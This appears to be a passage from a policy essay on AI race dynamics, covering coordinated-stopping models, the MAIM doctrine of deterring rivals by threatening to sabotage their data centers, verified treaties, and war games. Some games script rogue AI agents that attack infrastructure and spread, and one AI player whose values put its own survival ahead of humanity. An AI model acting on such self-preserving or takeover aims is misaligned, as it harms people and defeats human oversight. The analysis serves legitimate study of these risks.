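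This arrangement can fail if news of a stop takes too long to arrive. Stopping first then no longer makes the rival stop in time, and both firms may race until disaster is certain. Low trust can also make it fail. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. When both firms would prefer to stop together but trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop at once or race to the end. At high levels, two rational firms almost always stop.

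Faster detection does not always help, however. It also means that a firm loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms do this, neither stops first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent the firms from stopping early, even though a much larger improvement would lead them to stop early again.

Armstrong and his coauthors found that information made races more dangerous, while in this model information makes them safer if it arrives fast enough. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A state that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but one that knows its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. Inspectors for an AI treaty should therefore try to confirm that a program has halted while revealing as little as possible about how far it had progressed.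 They would also have to stay after the halt, because a government, unlike the firms in this model, can start again.

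## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that does not trust its rival to hold back can threaten to sabotage the rival's project instead of joining the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* centers on this threat. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

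### Why a rival would attack

A government watching a rival approach superintelligence may fear both that the rival will succeed and that it will lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten the government's survival, so it does not need to know which will happen. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even an American ally that does not fear American dominance would have reason to worry, because it would be no more likely than China to survive an uncontrolled American superintelligence.

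Hendrycks and his coauthors expect states to respond to a rival's AI project in steps. A state would start by spying on the project, then covertly interfere with it, then launch open cyberattacks on it. If these failed, the state could physically strike data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI, though they think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Strategists call this sequence an escalation ladder, and each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

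The threat is plausible because AI projects are currently easy to damage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a competitor would rather spend on AI.

It isn't always clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents it as the situation AI powers are already in, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect it to become the default as nations recognize the danger. Peter Wildeford and Delaney criticize this ambiguity in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and one defender of the paper conceded in a comment below their article that it could have been clearer.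 The defender interprets MAIM as both a factual claim that AI projects are vulnerable and a recommendation that states keep them vulnerable.

Much of the advice is about keeping the standoff from becoming a war. Governments should tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. They should build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparing to seek dominance. They should also agree on inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data center running a chatbot.

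Hendrycks and his coauthors do not expect the standoff to last forever. They hope states will eventually agree to develop superintelligence slowly, under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a deal to share the benefits. MAIM is meant to give states time to reach that agreement.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. It would do little against terrorist groups, which have no data centers to threaten, so the second part is to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments would track advanced chips somewhat as they track nuclear material, companies would protect their model weights, and developers would build safeguards into the models. The third part is competitiveness. The United States would bring AI into its economy and armed forces, and make more AI chips at home to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. A state can do all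 of this without trying to build superintelligence first.

The first two parts are in tension, because nonproliferation requires good security at AI companies, while MAIM requires that rivals can see into those companies and disrupt them. In a later article, Delaney concludes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies. Security would have to be good enough to keep out criminals but not the Chinese intelligence services. That might be possible, but it would be a strange standard for a company to aim for, and every weakness it left open could also help a rival steal the model.

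### The case against a crash program

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published four months after the USCC recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, rejects the idea. Its main objection is that such a program assumes China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of extinction, without trying to prevent it. A desert compound full of chips would be visible from space and its purpose would be obvious. China would have strong reasons to attack the project or start its own, so the program would make the United States less safe.

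This argument is close to that of *The Manhattan Trap* but leads to different advice. Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of attack as one more reason for both sides to hold back. Hendrycks and his coauthors want to use that danger deliberately as a deterrent. They consider a moratorium desirable in some respects but doubt that states would have the incentives or the means of verification to keep one.

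The argument against a crash program holds even if sabotage would only sometimes work. A 50 percent chance that a rival will disable the project, or fight a war over it, is a serious drawback, and the USCC's proposal did not mention it. But the argument is weaker if the program could survive an attack, which is why Gladstone's 2025 report focused so heavily on security. Better security would also remove the milder steps on the ladder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to racing, warn that if frontier projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

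### When the threat is credible

A threat is credible if the state making it would be better off carrying it out than doing nothing. The two-state game, in which a state loses 10 from defeat and 90 from loss of control, can show when this is true. A state that does nothing while its rival races expects to lose 14 if *p*, the chance that the rival loses control, is 5 percent, and 26 if it is 20 percent.

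Suppose that sabotage stops the project half the time and that escalation causes the saboteur a loss of 10 whether or not the sabotage works. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of 7 in the first case and 13 in the second. The threat is credible only in the second case, where the loss prevented exceeds the loss from escalation. The threshold for credibility is 12.5 percent.

The danger of losing control thus strengthens the threat only if the threatening state believes the danger is real. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. A Chinese government that shares this doubt has little reason to sabotage an American project, however dangerous the project really is. A government that expects superintelligence but thinks its makers will control it also has little reason for sabotage,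 unless the government is very afraid of defeat. If it counts defeat as a loss of 30 rather than 10, half of that is 15, and the threat is credible even when *p* is zero.

Deterrence makes a difference in this game mainly when the two governments disagree about *p*, a complication the MAIM literature mostly overlooks. Racing alone is worthwhile only when *p* is below 10 percent. If both governments agree on *p*, the threat becomes credible only when racing alone is already a bad choice. But if American officials put *p* at 5 percent and Chinese officials put it at 20, the Americans would want to race and the Chinese would be willing to stop them.

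A rival may also be able to race. The table compares the rival's options once the other state has started racing, and *q* is the chance of losing control if both race.

| Rival's estimate of *p* and *q* | Do nothing | Sabotage | Race too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | −14 | −17 | −9 |
| 20% and 25% | −26 | −23 | −22.5 |
| 20% and 30% | −26 | −23 | −27 |

Sabotage is the best reply only in the bottom row, where a second racer would add a lot of danger. In the middle row, racing is slightly better. A state that has no hope of competing can ignore the last column, and would choose sabotage in both of the last two rows. This supports an observation by Delaney and by Hendrycks and Khoja that Russia, with its weak AI industry, may have more reason than China to attack. The most likely saboteur could be someone other than the United States or China, although the debate is nearly always about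 those two.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

A credible threat of sabotage can still fail to deter. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue.

The game supports them. At *p* = 5 percent, racing alone is worth 5. If sabotage has a 50 percent chance of ending the project and no other effect, racing is still worth 2.5, against 0 for holding back. Even if sabotage always worked, the state would only waste its investment. But if escalation reduces the 2.5 payoff by 10, racing is worth −7.5 and the state should hold back. The prospect of a wider conflict therefore deters the state much more than the malfunction itself.

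Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, which convinces an opponent that an action will fail, and punishment, which convinces it that the consequences will outweigh the benefits. Denial is usually more stable because it threatens only the action itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mostly on denial, but in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than stop them. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model and repair or replace equipment. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. He argues that a delay will not deter a state that sees world domination or its own survival at stake, so the deterrer has to threaten punishment, which makes war more likely.

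Abecassis also says the threat might work better than this suggests, because leaders often dislike risk. They may refuse a gamble with a positive expected value if they are likely to lose a huge investment and start a confrontation. But an unprecedented technology could equally frighten leaders into gambles they would normally refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its project that it could otherwise spend on AI. If rivals reserve their most severe threats for the most dangerous methods, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. And if it fortifies itself and refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions to everyone else. This is a reasonable defense of a more modest policy, which would be worth having because it slows a race and makes it somewhat safer, but which would not guarantee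 that bids for dominance fail.

### Where to draw the line

Deterrence works best when both sides know what will trigger a response. In a nuclear standoff, a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI development consists of many small advances. Wildeford and Delaney fear that a state could approach superintelligence by "salami slicing", taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. For example, thousands of such systems might design their successors. This threshold is sensible because the same process could produce both a decisive lead and a loss of control. But companies already use AI for much of this work and will use it for more each year, so someone would have to decide when the last humans had stopped contributing.

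MIRI's critique adds that developers cannot control very precisely which abilities improve. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too, and developers can considerably improve a finished model by adding tools or training it further. A limit on dangerous abilities may therefore forbid useful products or allow a model that later becomes dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise lines. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia does not know exactly which intrusion into NATO airspace would lead a member to shoot down its aircraft, but would probably intrude more if it knew that no member ever would. States can also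 use mild attacks to show that a rival has gone too far.

This reply seems right about ambiguity in general but is less convincing for AI. A pilot knows whether the plane has crossed a border, but an AI company may not know whether its next model will be able to replace its researchers. A government could therefore cross a vague line by accident and honestly deny having done so.

A fast breakthrough would make any line less useful. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "fast takeoff" that takes minutes, hours or days. No intelligence service could detect that, brief its leaders and respond in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time. They also argue that inspections could support an earlier line if this one left too little margin. Delaney notes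 that the speed has to fall within a certain range, because a rival would notice too late if progress were too fast, and nobody would gain a lead worth attacking if it were too slow.

The replies on speed probably work if takeoff lasts a year but not if it lasts a few weeks, and a government can't know in advance which it will face. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Spies and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's ability to do research, and states would have years rather than weeks to respond to a violation. However, states would have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

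### Seeing what a rival is doing

Even a clear line is of little use if states can't tell when a rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that poor information could lead the United States to attack China for no reason after seeing it buy large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud service. The United States might also miss a new method that puts China ahead until it is too late.

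Intelligence agencies can observe chips and data centers much more easily than they can observe ideas. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025. DeepSeek attributed its low development cost partly to better algorithms, which satellites could not have detected. AI research is also spread over many companies and sites, and states have good reason to release false information about their own progress.

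Spying can make matters worse, because an agent close enough to judge a rival's progress is probably close enough to steal its work, and the victim cannot tell which the agent came to do. Arnold also describes how each side might decide to attack first, out of fear that the other would attack if it suspected a breakthrough.

The game gives a rough estimate of how certain a saboteur needs to be. At *p* = 20 percent, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 13 if the rival is building a superintelligence, and causes a loss of 10 whether or not it is. A state should therefore attack only if it is at least 77 percent sure that the rival is building one. An agency that has been surprised by DeepSeek might struggle to be that confident, and a leader who considers defeat unbearable might attack without that much confidence.

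Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for problems that any race to superintelligence would have. They argue that states would spy, misread each other and panic with or without the doctrine, and that inspections and regular talks would make mistakes less likely. They are right that the problem exists without MAIM. But a doctrine that treats preventive attack as legitimate could make it easier for a frightened government to act on bad information, so MAIM's supporters need to show that the inspections would accompany the threats.

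*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI's critique questions whether this would work. A state cannot credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line when it needs inspections to tell whether the project has crossed it. It would have to threaten something it can see instead, such as an ordinary data center, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence. Espionage could provide some initial evidence without inspections, since American and Chinese agencies will spy on each other's AI companies anyway. But the early stages, when states have only espionage to go on, would be the riskiest.

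### How concentrated the targets are

MAIM also needs targets that an attacker can find and the victim cannot quickly replace. Current AI data centers meet the first requirement well because the largest are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reported in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses mostly satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, and estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

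Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the Chinese site's capacity as about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a measure based on a widely used Nvidia chip. This implies that Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million. Horinger is now about as powerful as the world's largest AI data center was in August 2024. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still fewer than Colossus 1, an older site, had in February 2025.

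An attack on Colossus 2 would do enormous damage, but the United States has other giant sites. Facilities used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record at some point. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15 percent. A saboteur who wanted to stop American development, rather than one company's latest project, would have to damage several sites at about the same time, which is hard to do quietly.

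China would find its losses harder to replace. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and export controls limit what China can buy instead. MAIM therefore relies on a vulnerability that is mutual but uneven. China has the stronger motive to threaten sabotage because it is behind, but the United States has more spare capacity to absorb an attack.

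In the game, sabotage at *p* = 20 percent is worthwhile only if it has at least a 38 percent chance of success. At *p* = 5 percent, it needs at least a 71 percent chance. If developers learn to spread large projects over many smaller sites, or put them underground, the chance of success could drop below 38 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that moving AI underground would be slow and expensive, and that rivals would see it as a warning. Delaney adds that China might catch up while the Americans were building underground. These replies hold for the next few years, but they depend on AI continuing to need huge data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that inspections would have to replace sabotage if that changed.

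Satellites also reveal much less about what the chips are doing. A large site might be training a new model, answering questions from millions of customers, or running a recursion, and could switch between these without any change visible from above.

### Escalation to war

An attack on an AI project could start a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney think this risk alone might stop China from carrying out its threats. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If fear of such a response deters China from sabotage, its threats will be less effective at deterring the United States.

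Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American warnings to show that deterrence can work without clear lines. The warnings are better evidence for their critics, because if a vague nuclear threat has protected the power grid from cyberattack, it may also protect data centers, particularly once they are as important to the economy as the grid.

In the game, the saboteur's assumed loss from escalation was 10. If sabotage had a 15 percent chance of leading to a war as bad as losing control of a superintelligence, the expected loss would be 13.5, slightly more than the loss sabotage prevents at *p* = 20 percent. A cyberattack that delays one project probably carries a much lower risk of such a war, while a missile strike on a data center in Tennessee may well carry a higher one. Threats of milder attacks are therefore the most believable, but those attacks are also the least likely to stop the project.

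Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defense with aggression, because a state that tries to gain power over everyone else has acted unilaterally first. They believe governments could come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war, and note that MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930. Norms do change, but for now training an AI is a normal commercial activity, and a government that bombed a data center to stop it would look like the aggressor to most of the world, including its own citizens. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

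### The comparison with nuclear retaliation

Mutual assured destruction works because each side knows it could not escape retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney list features of nuclear weapons that make this so, and find that AI sabotage lacks most of them. A country can see missiles coming and knows who launched them. Enough of its own weapons would survive to hit back, and they would almost certainly cause terrible damage. The weapons also could not escape their owner's control, as an AI system might.

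Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison was only meant to explain the idea, and that MAIM works by preemption rather than retaliation. States would attack a project before it became dangerous, so they would not need weapons that survive a first strike. They also would not need to prove who was responsible for an attack, because a successful attack stops the project no matter who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the American effort to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons a better parallel.

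Covert sabotage answers some of the objections but raises others. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild attacks to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. Covert attacks may stop a project, but they are a poor way to negotiate, because a government that does not know who damaged its data center, or thinks the damage was an accident, cannot learn what the attacker wants.

The parallel with Iran is also limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer an American attack with, while the United States and China both have them. Preemption between them would carry the danger of nuclear confrontation as well as the uncertainty of sabotage. Retaliation also has the advantage that a state can wait until the attack is certain, whereas preemption requires it to act on a forecast.

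### How likely the standoff is

Delaney has tried to estimate the chance that events will go as MAIM predicts, with the United States ahead and China trying to stop it. His argument has three premises.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action against American AI | 60% |
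| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

These probabilities multiply to about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. But he counts the second premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months. By his definitions, then, the chance of such a delay is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance of both that delay and the United States giving way. The difference of 17 percentage points covers the cases MAIM's critics fear most, in which China does serious damage and the United States fights on or keeps racing.

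The estimates are one analyst's judgment, and his premises leave out the possibility that the United States would hold back because it expected an attack. Still, they help identify what a critic has to deny. For example, someone can think that China would certainly attack and still reject MAIM because they expect the United States to respond with force.

To judge whether states should want this standoff, Delaney compares three outcomes: a MAIM crisis that turns into a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not try to stop. The choice depends on how bad the war would be, how far extra time would help researchers learn to control AI, and how much one minds sharing the future with the Chinese government. An adviser might accept a considerable risk of war to get a long pause if they think control is nearly hopeless without one, but should not if they think control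 is fairly easy.

### Verified agreement

A treaty would have the same aim as deterrence, to stop anyone from building a superintelligence alone, but each side would rely on inspections rather than the threat of sabotage. In 2025, MIRI researchers including Abecassis drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of AI training runs, ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and track AI chips and how they are used. People could keep using existing AI. The drafters admit that the world would lose some benefits of more advanced systems, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspectors might learn sensitive information. They also accept that governments could abuse some of the new powers, but consider this less dangerous than the present course.

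The draft answers several objections to MAIM. It sets limits early, on things that inspectors can count, so a state would not have to guess whether a rival's laboratory was about to produce something terrible. One weakness is that two governments that distrust each other would have to sign it and let inspectors in, whereas MAIM can start with whatever spying and sabotage each side can already do.

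Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this makes deterrence a natural route to an agreement. States rarely accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and the fear of sabotage could provide one. An agreement also needs a way to deal with cheating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce a moratorium. MIRI's researchers and MAIM's proponents therefore disagree less about whether to use force than about when to threaten it and what rule it should enforce. An attack on a site that breaks a published limit would probably be easier to justify, and less likely to rest on a mistake, than an attack based on a guess about what a rival's AI could do next year.

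Two of the RAND critics have worked on alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, which Karl Mueller wrote with David Frelinger, proposes that the United States prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough instead of trying to win the race or limit progress. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons. This would reduce the reward for racing and the temptation to attack first. The strategy does less about loss of control, because a country prepared for a rival's new weapons may still be helpless against a superintelligence that no one controls.

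Resilience can also hinder the other approaches. A country that spreads its computing over many protected sites is safer from sabotage, but inspectors would have more sites to find and be less likely to find them. Hendrycks and colleagues last revised *Superintelligence Strategy* in April 2025, when the largest AI data center had about a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2. The companies and governments now planning the next sites are deciding, intentionally or not, how easy those sites will be to attack or inspect.

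## War games and crisis simulations

Formal models and deterrence theory rely on guesses about how officials would behave when frightened and badly informed. A war game puts people in that position so that researchers can watch what they do. In tabletop exercises about AI, players act as presidents, ministers or company heads and decide how to respond to events that a facilitator describes.

A game can reveal options that the designers had not considered, information that players find they need, and questions that divide a group. It can't provide the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, because the AI's behavior has to come from the script, the dice, the facilitator or another player. If the designers write a story in which an AI escapes, that is not evidence that a real one would. A game is also a weak guide to what real leaders would do. The players have nothing at stake,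 know that the crisis will end in a few hours, and often came because they were already interested in the subject.

### Races and attacks in Intelligence Rising

A group of academics has been developing the board game Intelligence Rising since 2019. Four teams typically play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). There is also an online version, but players tend to lose interest or answer email during the game.

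*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. Axios quotes its finding that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms", which stress safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. In the games, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the frontrunner from deploying a radically transformative AI.

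The attacks came from the players, who did not get the idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* because the games took place before it introduced MAIM in March 2025. Yudkowsky had, however, publicly proposed airstrikes on rogue data centers in 2023. The attacks give some support to the MAIM prediction that a state would rather attack than watch a rival win. They give less support to the hope that the threat of attack would deter anyone, since the leader in these games carried on until somebody attacked.

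The 43 games are weaker evidence about racing than 43 independent tests would be, because they share a basic design. If that design rewards speed, almost every game will produce a race. Players in a board game with rival teams also tend to assume they are supposed to win. "Generally" and "often" summarize what facilitators saw, and facilitators may remember a missile strike better than successful diplomacy.

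In Intelligence Rising, the race arises from the players' choices. Players can also choose to neglect safety, but the game determines what damage an unsafe AI then causes.

### Who attacked Los Angeles?

RAND's exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. Its analysts have run hundreds of them, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organizations. One session had 11 analysts and one official, and another had only officials.

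In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

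The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Essential partner |

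The players saw that they could not do all of these at once. A government cannot easily ask Beijing for close cooperation on network security while rushing forces toward Taiwan.

The payoffs from the two-state game roughly indicate how sure officials should be before they treat China as the attacker. Suppose the right response would avert the harm in either case, wrongly confronting China would mean a loss of 90 because the AI would spread unchecked, and wrongly cooperating with China would mean a loss of 10. Officials should then confront China only if they are more than 90 percent sure it was responsible. If they count defeat by China as a loss of 90 too, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Two advisers who read the same intelligence reports could therefore recommend opposite responses if they weigh defeat by China differently.

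Players in every run also worried about what might be hit next, and said this uncertainty would push them to act more aggressively. Unfortunately, officials would feel the most pressure to act when they were least certain who was responsible.

The players wanted to take steps that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would allow time to investigate, but players in all four runs doubted that the government could shut down systems on a large scale.

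Knowing who built an AI agent would not necessarily show who was to blame for an attack it carried out. If a Chinese company's model attacked, Beijing might have ordered it, a criminal might have stolen the model and used it, or the model might have acted against its makers' wishes. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted to be able to trace an agent's origin and determine whether an attack was intentional. A government that had ordered an attack could falsely claim that its system had escaped, and a government whose system really had escaped might struggle to convince others. The covert sabotage that MAIM relies on would make this worse by giving each side more reason to suspect the other.

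### What the players wanted prepared

Players requested many things that a government would have to build before a crisis. They wanted a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, which might require help from AI companies, where most of the experts work. They wanted communications that a rogue AI could not compromise, backups for finance, food and health care, and shutdown switches, which some thought would have to be physical parts of the machines. Players in every run also wanted a way to counterattack the AI. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

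All four groups considered cooperation with China vital in the second turn, and players said setting up a back channel in advance would help. This is probably the most useful result for the debate about racing, because a government could open such a channel without giving up any AI research. The channel would also help if the attacker turned out to be a terrorist group.

The players could not agree on what civilians should do. Some thought the public might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

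None of this indicates how likely such a crisis is. Smith and colleagues say they emphasized loss of control because the potential harm is so large, and they wrote it into the second turn. The confusion in the first turn is better evidence because it shows how experienced people responded to incomplete information, but they had still been prompted. They had come to an exercise about AGI, and its briefing raised the possibility of shutting down systems to contain AI agents. Officials responding to a real blackout might take much longer to suspect that no human was behind it.

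### Accelerate or make a deal

Two Moonshots is the RAND scenario closest to the racing dilemma. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

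Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who emphasized the safety risks were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have to bypass normal government procedures.

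The players' choice to accelerate matches what the formal models predict, but the script made it an easy choice because China is already racing and a company is asking the players for help. Players often suggested more capital and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give AI companies access to classified data. They might have chosen differently if Beijing had opened with an offer to stop.

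Players also had trouble deciding whether to believe that China could reach AGI in a year and that the American company had reached it. Both claims came from organizations with reasons to exaggerate.

### Giving the AI a player

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI that improves AI leads to superhuman systems by the end of 2027. In the group's tabletop exercise, one player acts as the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes taking that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, and the other roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

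Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got a system that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity. The designers had made dangerous values possible, the roll determined whether the AI had them, and the players then had a chance to prevent the worst. Loss of control was therefore neither certain nor a discovery made during play.

A human playing a superintelligence probably makes it too weak. Adler, for example, could only try plans that he could think of himself. A facilitator who already believes that a superintelligence would find a way to succeed may make it too strong by judging its plans generously, but the two errors may not cancel out.

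*AI 2027* reports that about 25 tabletop exercises informed its original scenario. Later games, such as Adler's, used the scenario's pace of development. If players in those games find that events move too fast for governments to respond, that result largely follows from the forecast, so it is not independent evidence for it.

War games are better used to test how different premises change the outcome. One participant played two versions and reported opposite endings. In one, a competent and very worried American government led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China could not stop an American frontrunner that had more computing power and did not share its fears, and even economic partners such as Brazil would not back its counterproposal. That game also began only about nine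 months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy.

These two games suggest that a cautious state that is behind has little to offer a leading state that expects to win and does not fear the result. The cautious state's best option might then be to share evidence of danger with the leading state. However, two games are too few to establish which country has to be afraid for an agreement to work.

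The second game also included non-nuclear missile strikes that destroyed data centers and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan immediately became more valuable, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. This gave everyone a new reason to fight over Taiwan, where a war could already have started, even though supporters of sabotage usually hope that destroying data centers would calm a race.

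### Other government and think-tank games

Most other recent exercises with published descriptions concern AI that people misuse or direct. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), members of two House committees played the US government in a crisis set in summer 2027. Their opponent, according to CSIS, was an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent represented the Chinese government, so the adversary was a state in control of its tools. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND scenario, run ten times with 119 participants, in which the danger was a virus designed with AI.

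In April 2026, the US Army gathered 14 cybersecurity executives at the Pentagon for an exercise with the stated purpose of speeding up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defense, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Participants in an exercise with that purpose are unlikely to spend much time on whether the agents would obey instructions.

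The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, did include possible loss of control in *Responding to the Unknown*. Players received ambiguous intelligence about an incident at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI. This resembles the first turn of Robot Insurgency, but the similarity shows only that two groups of designers worried about the same confusion.

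*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. The exercise is relevant to racing as well as misuse because acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The officials also could not reliably assess the model themselves and had to depend on what the company told them.

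A government that ran a crash program would face the same conflict of interest on a far larger scale. The sessions do not prove that the conflict would arise, because the designers wrote it into the script, but a minister who had promised victory might plausibly hesitate to announce that the winning system was unsafe. Agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance, as the officials requested, would also help, because without them the players spent time arguing over whether they were in a crisis at all.

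### Whether playing changes minds about racing

Some designers hope that playing will change participants' minds. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring Intelligence Rising to the Trump administration to help it realize that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. Adler's title says that playing changed his thinking, but he was not a skeptic beforehand, since he already believed that nobody knew how to make AI systems behave as intended.

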